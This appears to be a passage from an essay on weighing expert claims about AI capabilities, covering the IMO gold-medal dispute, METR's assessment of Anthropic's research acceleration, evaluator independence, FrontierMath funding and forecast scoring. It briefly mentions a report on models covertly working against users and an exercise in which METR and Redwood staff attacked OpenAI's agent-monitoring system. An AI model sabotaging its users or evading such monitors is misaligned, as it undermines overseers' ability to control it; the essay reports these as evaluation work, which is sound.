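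The Edinburgh case suggests that attacks on the legitimacy of a debate are fairly ordinary in scientific controversies, although Amnon Eden (2016) thought them unusual. In *The Singularity Controversy*, he complained that criticism of concerns about AI "delegitimises the debate".

Calling a company's statements marketing is also a way of excluding the company from the experts, since it treats those statements as advertising rather than science. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a friend who works in cybersecurity told Marcus that the company seemed to be "planting seeds in the hype garden". In July 2026 a Washington Examiner headline quoted a security expert calling Anthropic's warnings "pure hype" (Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*).

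Heidy Khlaaf, whom Marcus cited on Mythos Preview, makes a more technical charge. She and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. Khlaaf and Myers West see the developers as expanding into safety engineering and want to push them out again.

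People who build AI also have an interest in limiting who counts as an expert. One of the objections Yampolskiy lists is "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders". If only people who write code may judge AI systems, the builders answer only to each other, which protects their autonomy. Politicians can make the same distinction on the builders' behalf. Khlaaf and Myers West quote US Vice-President JD Vance's remark that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building.

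### Who could award a gold medal?

A much narrower dispute between two companies in July 2025 makes it easier to see what an attack on standing can establish. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On Saturday 19 July, the day after the organisers announced the student winners, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI and agreed on 35 points out of 42.

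Staff at Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI had announced its result too early and without official marking. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* reports that Thang Luong, who led Google's attempt, pointed out that the organisers "have their grading guideline". On the Monday, Google announced that it had also scored 35, and the Olympiad's own markers had certified its result. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered.

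Reserving the word "gold" for officially marked scripts suited Google, but Luong was right that OpenAI's markers lacked the official mark schemes. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), Joseph Myers had written on 28 June that a proper comparison with human scores required these schemes, which are not public, and that AI developers should already have asked the organisers for help. He wrote this before the contest, so he could not have been taking sides over the scores.

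In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen (2025) describes the official marking process, in which he took part as a coordinator, the Olympiad's term for a marker. Before seeing any scripts, the coordinators for each problem agree how many points each kind of partial progress is worth. They then meet the leader of each national team, who argues for the students' marks. Chen's group had a harsh scheme for problem 3 in 2025, and several times he had to call over a senior colleague to assure a leader that it was that strict.

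A mark scheme matters most for answers with gaps, because a complete and correct proof gets seven points under any scheme. OpenAI had published its proofs, so others could check them for gaps. In the comments under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader thought the proofs he had looked at were complete. Another expected full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5, but had not gone through problem 3, the one with Chen's strict scheme. The cut-off for gold was 35, so a single lost point would have meant silver.

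Luong's objection was therefore a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's model had earned a gold medal, but not much reason to doubt that it had solved five of the six problems.

Google's certificate also covered less than it seemed to. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Such marking would have involved no team leaders and little discussion among coordinators. The post does not name the companies, and Google said it had been working with the organisers since the previous year, so the description may not apply to its result. The post also points out that the Olympiad publishes students' marks even when they score zero on a problem. There were no formal rules for AI entrants, so a company that did badly could presumably have not announced its result.

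Even perfect marking could not have shown how the models produced their answers. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, praised Google's solutions as clear and precise, but said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company had used and whether any humans had helped (Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*). Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), ends with a note making the same reservation. Google also disclosed in the announcement that it had given the model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems. The public had only each company's word that its model had worked unaided within the time limit, even in Google's case, where the marks were official.

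The medal may not have been worth so much argument. Chen thought comparing medals distracted more than it helped, and advised his readers to work through the problems and solutions themselves. He found the first five problems surprisingly accessible that year. The sixth was extremely hard, and neither model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that earlier in 2025 a version of Google's Gemini had solved a problem of medium-to-hard difficulty from the American olympiad. Anyone who knew that could learn little from the gold medals, regardless of who had awarded them.

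By July 2026 official marking had become a selling point. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu announced a perfect score and said that no language model had achieved one before "under the IMO's official judging process", which excludes developers that had marked their own models' work. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that another Chinese company, Huawei, also announced full marks, and that only seven of the 666 students got them. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same questions to four leading models himself and reported 42 out of 42 for each. His test was unofficial, but that mattered little after so many other perfect scores.

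### A test for attacks on standing

Luong's objection was informative because he named something OpenAI's markers had not seen, and because the claim to a medal depended on it. An attack on somebody's standing deserves attention when it meets both conditions:

- The attacker names a specific thing that the person has not seen or cannot do.
- The claim in dispute depends on that thing.

An attack that fails either condition only moves authority from one side to the other. Opponents of a company will call its announcement hype whether or not the announcement is true, so the word should barely change a reader's estimate of whether it is. Crossing out the label ("hype", "non-coder", "denier") often helps a reader see what remains of the attack.

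Apart from the phrases about overhyping and the hype garden, Marcus's friend wrote in the text message that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and expressed doubts about the test conditions and human help. These points are specific, and the claims about Mythos Preview's attacks depended on them, as the missing browser sandbox in the Firefox test showed. But the friend also admitted to not having read all of Anthropic's write-ups, where Carlini and colleagues had described many of the conditions. The message therefore gave Marcus's readers good reasons to look at the test conditions, but no reason to think that the results were false. A reader who saw only the words "pure hype", without the expert's reasons, would not know what to check.

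Whether it matters that someone is a "non-coder" depends on what they are claiming. Pointing out that two models had different budgets, for instance, takes no programming skill. Marcus's lack of experience with Mythos Preview weakened his guess about its abilities, but not his case for government oversight. Yampolskiy is right to object to the "non-coder" charge as a general disqualification, but he does something similar when he dismisses commentators on AI safety for being web developers, psychologists or "professional atheists". A psychologist may have missed an important argument about AI risk, but showing that requires identifying the argument.

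Yampolskiy's attack on AI researchers is harder to assess. His analogy works for emergency exits, but a cement expert is the right person to ask whether a concrete staircase will hold. Many questions about AI risk are partly of this second kind. For instance, a model's builders are well placed to know how long it can pursue a plan without losing track. Yampolskiy also makes the more specific criticism that many commentators seem not to know the main books and arguments about AI risk. This is worth checking when a sceptic overlooks the literature's answer to an objection.

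Yampolskiy also compares safety researchers to oncologists, whose opinions on cancer we prefer to those of lawyers. But oncologists have seen many tumours. Superintelligent systems, as he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, do not exist yet, so nobody can test them for safety. Researchers who specialise in them may have better arguments than other people, but in 2021 they could not have had comparable experience. The comparison has since become more reasonable for the risks of existing models, because there is now much more behaviour to study.

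Khlaaf and Myers West do best on this test because they say exactly what is missing. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined setting, and it has to meet a threshold that someone else has already set. At the highest of the four standard levels, a safety system may fail only once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. They complain that AI developers use the term for arguments that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving such a number or defining a catastrophe. They say much the same about red-teaming. In computer security the term means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI it has come to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful.

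A claim that a model is safe enough for a hospital or an army depends on these missing pieces, so the attack is strong there. A reader without training can follow it up by asking which use the safety case covers and what failure rate it allows. A capability claim doesn't depend on them. Nobody needs a hazard analysis to establish that Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on a test version of Firefox. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that the public, not the people who measure a risk, should decide how much of it to accept. That argument is about who should hold power, so it would stand even if the developers' measurements were excellent.

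### Can boundary work show who is right?

Gieryn's account explains why people draw lines between experts and non-experts, but not whether they draw them in the right place, so someone who wants to know what to believe might reasonably call it useless. Edinburgh's anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect from the phrenologists, but they were also right, since the bumps on a skull do not reveal a person's character. A sociologist who recorded only who gained from excluding the phrenologist Combe would give the same account if phrenology had been true.

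Gieryn wrote that nobody could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of "bad faith", because science really is both theoretical and empirical, and both pure and applied. Each of them chose the true description that helped them most. In his later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, he examined disputes including those over cold fusion and organic farming, and found no stable criteria that separate science from everything else. A reader therefore can't settle these arguments with a definition of science or expertise.

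Still, people seldom look hard for mistakes that favour them, so when a line serves the person who drew it, there is reason to check it, though not to assume it is wrong. One check is whether the person draws it in the same place every time. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of comparing the dangers of AI to those of nuclear technology while discarding the risk thresholds that nuclear engineers developed. The Academy's panel moved its line between science and technology in much the same way. The developers might have a good answer, for example that methods designed for reactors don't suit a general-purpose model, but they should give that answer if they use the comparison.

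Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. One of his critics in Edinburgh, the philosopher William Hamilton, took measurements and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's figures were irrelevant. Few people in Combe's audience could have repeated the measurements, but they could have noticed that he had told them to trust observation and then changed his description of the science when the observations went against him.

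## Checking what each expert has seen and what each stands to gain

Thang Luong objected that OpenAI's markers had not seen the official Olympiad mark schemes. This was true, but he also worked for the company competing with OpenAI for the same medal. Readers needed to know both facts to judge his objection.

In disputes over AI, it is hard to consider an expert's access separately from their interests, because the people who have seen the most of a model usually have the most at stake. A reader who listened only to disinterested experts would therefore hear mainly from those who had seen the least. For example, a developer's engineers often own shares in the company, while a critic with nothing to gain from the product may have seen only the system card.

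### Levels of access

People who judge a capability claim have roughly one of five levels of access, starting with the least:

1. published results, such as system cards and benchmark scores
2. the released model, which anyone can use
3. a version of the model without its safeguards, often before release
4. the developer's unpublished documents
5. the developer's internal data, and its staff

Someone with only the published results can notice an unfair comparison or an exaggerated conclusion, but can't see the failures the company left out.

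People can try the released model on tasks they choose, but this works badly for dangerous abilities because developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. If Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's restricted model, refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns something about its safety controls but almost nothing about whether the model could write one. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards. Even then, they see only how the finished model behaves, not, for instance, whether its training data contained the test answers.

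A reviewer who sees a developer's unpublished documents can tell whether the public version omits anything important, but still relies on the developer to have written down the right things. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to work covertly against the people using them. Anthropic shared drafts with METR both with and without redactions.

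Internal data can change the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding recent unreleased models makes that argument hard to sustain, so an outsider could have reasoned carefully from the public data and still reached the wrong answer.

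A higher level of access does not always include the ones below it. The AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview itself, but its published results do not draw on the model's training records. METR has seen scores for models that it never ran. So it is more useful to ask whether a judge has seen what a particular claim depends on than how much they have seen in total. Judges also need the skill to use their access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

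### METR at Anthropic

METR had its most extensive access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when it studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power each stage used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model.

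Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators got more than they had expected, although the company could refuse individual requests. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models and were not given the chance.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

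Part of the evidence was a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

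*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure also fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The published numbers alone are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a near-tripling.

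The team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher at the company said hiring was probably the biggest of these. The team guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. In return, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.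 METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on the evaluators' judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Under these terms, Anthropic could hide facts that pointed towards faster or slower progress, but it could not make the evaluators report a different estimate or pretend that they had published everything. A reader who believes the estimate of "about twice" is therefore relying mostly on METR and only a little on the index. Even some of METR's own staff are in this position. Ajeya Cotra works there but took no part in the project and read only the public version, not the unredacted one. She treated the finding as very important news about AI risk (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically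 accelerating AI research right now*).

The evaluators could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same document, the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, the evaluators calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. They thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

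METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold at two. Cotra explains that its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as observed or expected progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what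 it expected from future models.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. He found that confidence did not simply rise with access, and that the people who knew the technology best were not the surest of it. He described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) and later named a chapter after it, "The Certainty Trough" (MacKenzie, 1998).

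The guidance engineers who produced the missile accuracy figures had many doubts about them, because they knew how much judgment had gone into them. Officers and officials who were committed to the missile programme, but only used the figures, tended to treat them as settled. The greatest doubts came from outsiders who were hostile to the programme or committed to a rival technology. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips into a trough for the committed users and then climbs steeply.

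The hostile outsiders sometimes had a good point. American crews test-fired missiles west across the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, so critics could ask whether accuracy on one route implied accuracy on the other. Barry Goldwater, who wanted more bombers, made the reliability of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

AI companies partly fit MacKenzie's pattern. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and McCandlish wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much". MacKenzie's guidance engineers expressed similar doubts. But people who build AI models also use them all day. In informal emoji polls on the company's internal chat, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The evaluators treated this as very loose evidence. An employee may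 therefore have a producer's doubts about estimates of the company's progress and still praise the model as a committed user.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic staff. It asked what question employees were given and how long they spent answering it, and suggested leaving such surveys out of system cards if Anthropic didn't think much of them.

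Some insiders are frightened as well as unsure. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. Mowshowitz complains that people with inside information had been raising the alarm for some time, and wonders why anybody was surprised when METR's report also gave cause for alarm.

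Such fears are compatible with MacKenzie's pattern, even though these insiders do not doubt the technology's power, because the pattern concerns confidence that a product does what its makers want. An engineer can be convinced that the next model will be powerful and still be very unsure that anyone will be able to control it.

It is harder to know how much to infer from the alarm. People who already believed AI was dangerous were more likely to join a company founded on that worry, so many of its employees would be alarmed whatever they had seen at work. Fear that began after someone saw a particular model is better evidence than fear they brought with them. Similarly, METR is more credible because its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration before it looked.

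An anonymous post on a reading group's blog, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph's horizontal axis mixes how close people are to the work with which side their politics or employment puts them on. Goldwater was far from the guidance laboratories, but his preference for bombers explains his doubts better than the distance does.

The objection is right, and it matters more for AI than for missiles. A researcher who resigns in protest knows the work well but is hostile to the company. A volunteer who maintains curl has no inside view of an AI laboratory and may still think well of the people there. The trough is still a good reason not to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, but to find out why someone is confident, a reader has to look at their interests separately.

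### What each side gains

Almost everybody who comments on a capability claim gains something from one verdict or the other, and many could gain from either.

| | Gains if people believe the claim | Gains if people doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Sales, investment, recruits and influence over policy | Fewer safety obligations, less attention from regulators, less help to rivals |
| **AI practitioner** | Demand for their skills, and a higher value for any shares | Little, unless they work for a competitor |
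| **Security professional** | Bigger budgets for defence | Reassurance that their own work is hard to automate |
| **Security vendor** | Worried customers | Customers who prefer its product to a general-purpose model |
| **Outside evaluator** | Funders and governments who see a need for testing | Goodwill from a developer that wants to seem safe |
| **Academic critic** | Support for regulation, if they want it | Readers who come for scepticism, and consistency with earlier articles |

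Security vendors' financial interests are easy to overlook because vendors speak as practitioners. Fort's experiments with cheap models supported the view that the system built around a model matters more than the model, and his company, AISLE, sells such a system. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models could do a year of penetration testing in three weeks, which gave customers a reason to buy more of the defences it sells, though both companies' claims may be true.

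Critics usually have no financial stake in whether a company's claims about its AI are true, but they can have a reputational one. A writer with a large audience for scepticism about AI would find it embarrassing to say that the claims were accurate. This interest is weaker than a developer's, but it lasts longer because it carries over from one model to the next.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says on its home page that the companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also provided access and tokens. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Finding that AI was speeding up AI research helps to justify that budget, and a report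 that annoyed Anthropic might have made METR's next visit harder to arrange.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's view that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial condition and still depend on Anthropic for future access. Anthropic also supplied METR's team of six with equipment and workspace, and kept the power to require redactions. The best evidence that an evaluator can resist such pressure is a record of publishing findings that are unwelcome to the company it assesses. During 2026, METR reported new vulnerabilities in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring their own AI agents, and Anthropic widened METR's access afterwards.

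Developers have the most conflicted interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A high figure for acceleration supports that argument. But a high figure would also take the company past its own safety threshold, and the evidence for it might help competitors. The August wording leaned towards a low figure and the November filing towards a high one. Readers who knew of Anthropic's interests could not have worked out from them which way to correct its statements, but they had reason to give those statements less weight, whichever way they pointed.

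### Statements that cost the speaker something

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (2017), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero discusses strategic expertise, in which experts may have reasons to say something other than what they believe. A novice then has to judge an expert's sincerity as well as their competence, and greater competence makes an insincere expert harder to catch.

One remedy is to look for statements that run against the speaker's interest. American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they can make an exception for one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. When Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remote Linux flaws it found after several thousand scans, they made the product look weaker. Readers could believe this admission much more readily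 than the same post's count of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities.

A company that says "Our model is too dangerous to release" seems to be making an admission, but it is also advertising the model. It makes sense to ask what the company gives up or risks. It can make the statement without giving anything up, but it loses sales, at least for a while, if it actually withholds the model. The restriction of Mythos Preview is therefore better evidence of sincere worry than any phrase in the announcement. A company also risks more by making a false claim in a securities filing than in a blog post, because investors can sue over a false filing.

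Some invented numbers illustrate how an interest in the outcome can weaken a claim as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is a leap in capability. The developer would announce a leap with a probability of 0.95 if there had been one, and 0.70 if there had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or 1.36, so the announcement raises the probability of a leap to 58 per cent. An outside evaluator would report a leap with a probability of 0.80 if it were real, since its tests might miss it, and 0.10 if it were not. That ratio is 8, so the evaluator's report raises the probability from 50 per cent to 89. In this example, the developer is less likely than the evaluator to miss a real leap, but its announcement is weak evidence because it would probably announce a leap even if there had not been one.

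The developer's silence, unlike its claims, is stronger evidence than the evaluator's. The developer has a 0.05 chance of saying nothing if there has been a real leap and a 0.30 chance if there has not, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of one-sixth and lowers the probability of a leap from 50 per cent to 14. The evaluator's corresponding chances are 0.20 and 0.90, so its silence lowers the probability only to 18 per cent. A developer eager to promote its work would probably announce a real leap. But if it has its own reasons for keeping quiet, as Anthropic did about the details of its research, the 0.05 figure would have to be considerably higher.

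### Who paid for FrontierMath?

To interpret the evaluator's figures in that example, readers need to know who the evaluator is working for. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems on which the best models scored under 2 per cent. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

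In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on FrontierMath complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

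Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. It was preparing problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10 per cent. The lower score didn't show that anyone had cheated, because the released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

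None of this made the problems any easier, and it gave no direct evidence that OpenAI had trained on them. But a reader who had known it in December should have been less confident in the result. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, could see most of the answers and had scored its own model, while most people would have assumed that the benchmark was independent and kept secret from the company. A high score was still more likely if o3 was good at mathematics, but these arrangements created more ways for it to score well even if it wasn't.

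The arrangement also shows why disclosing company funding matters more than avoiding it. Hard benchmarks are expensive, and AI companies are willing to pay for them. Disclosure gives readers a reason to ask for a test on problems the sponsor has never seen. In its later work on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI credited a model from OpenAI's competitor with the larger lead, which is at least hard to explain as loyalty to its former sponsor.

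### The dismissals at OpenAI

People inside a developer can correct its public statements only if they are free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

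Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. The company maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides have an interest in being believed. A company that says it takes safety seriously does not want a reputation for firing people who raise concerns, and people who have lost their jobs would rather be known as whistleblowers than as rule-breakers. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a researcher could tell an evaluator something it needed to know and break a confidentiality rule by doing so. Outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly without reading the policy and the messages, which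 they don't have.

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its remaining staff now have a reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator something awkward. If they say nothing in public about problems with the next model, their silence will be weaker evidence than before that it has none. This makes an evaluator with its own access to the data more valuable, because it depends less on staff being willing to speak up.

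OpenAI had given outsiders some access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### Interests and arguments

An expert's stake in a claim is a reason to give less weight to their word, but not to an argument whose steps and premises other people can check. Fort's scan of whole operating-system kernels would be just as good or bad an experiment if a university had run it. The fact that AISLE sells scanners is a reason to look at how he counted the bugs and to wonder about the experiments he didn't publish, but it isn't itself a fault in the result.

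Cotra's analysis mixes testimony with argument. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from using more computing power for training and from finding better methods. Suppose each contributed half of the old pace, and computing power is growing no faster than before. Better methods then have to arrive three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

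Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing power for experiments. In the simplest model that treats the two as equally important, the speed of discovery depends on them like this:

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI adds only to the labour, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra also accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to roughly 10 times today. She notes that this is close to the 12 times staff reported in their emoji polls.

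Anyone can check the squaring, so it doesn't matter there that she works for METR. Anyone can also dispute the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. But readers have to take METR's word for the doubling she starts from, and the result is very sensitive to it. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, a figure that would not have surprised METR's team, better methods would have to arrive 1.6 times as fast and the researchers' labour would need to rise only about 2.6 times. A reader who doubts METR's estimate should therefore doubt her conclusion too, even if her reasoning is sound.

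In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that case and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

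METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. But by then it had the results of its own tests, and there had been no public reports of the model automating any key field. METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was true, even though the company had an interest in it and had argued for it badly.

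## Comparing past judgments with what happened

One of METR's reasons for accepting Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 was that nothing had happened that contradicted it. People who could not follow Anthropic's argument can still make this kind of check by waiting and then comparing what an expert predicted with what happened.

### Goldman's eclipse

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence a novice has for choosing between experts. But a record is hard for novices to check, because they have to know which of the expert's past answers were right and they have no confident opinions about the field.

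Goldman argues that novices may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can judge that prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to check it by looking up. If one person's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, even if they have learned no astronomy themselves.

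A correct answer is less likely to be luck when the question has many possible answers. A doctor who cures a patient has picked one medicine out of tens of thousands. Similarly, a test score is hard to predict to within a few points by luck, whereas a forecast that AI will improve next year would almost certainly be right.

Goldman also thought that a few proven experts could help novices find others, because experts train people and can vouch for their colleagues. He admitted that novices only occasionally have access to the records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

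### Keeping score

People who follow AI have more predictions to check than Goldman's juror does, but they can't score most of them. A usable prediction has a deadline and describes the outcome precisely enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it happened. It also gives a probability, so that a confident mistake lowers the forecaster's score more than a tentative one. Somebody also has to settle the list of predictions before the results come in.

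The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 commentators each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. About three will get all five right, and they are the most likely to mention their record.

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. The scorer writes 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, subtracts that from the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages the squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts by one person:

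| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model will complete a named simulated attack by 30 June | 0.80 | Yes | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| A named company will release its best model for free download by 30 September | 0.30 | No | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| A model will solve a named mathematical problem by 31 December | 0.10 | Yes | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The average is 0.94 ÷ 3, or about 0.31. This forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but still did worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time, because the third forecast was very confident and wrong. If they had given the mathematical problem a 40 per cent chance, that forecast would still have been wrong, but their average would have improved to 0.16.

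*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a good example of a record that outsiders can use. In each of five categories, including video and mathematics, its author named an easier task that they estimated AI had about an 80 per cent chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. If those estimates are sound, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The author published a provisional check in August, which left readers time to object before the deadline.

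The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Few commentators are as open about their mistakes. But a success rate of 48 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how likely the events seemed beforehand.

### When a good record misleads

Philosophers have usually said that track records are hard to use because laypeople can't get hold of them and can't assess them if they do. The philosopher Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, adds that records can be unfair even when they are available. A top scientist may take on only the hardest questions and so be wrong more often than a mediocre one. Experts may also share mostly their controversial opinions, since nobody pays attention to the uncontroversial ones.

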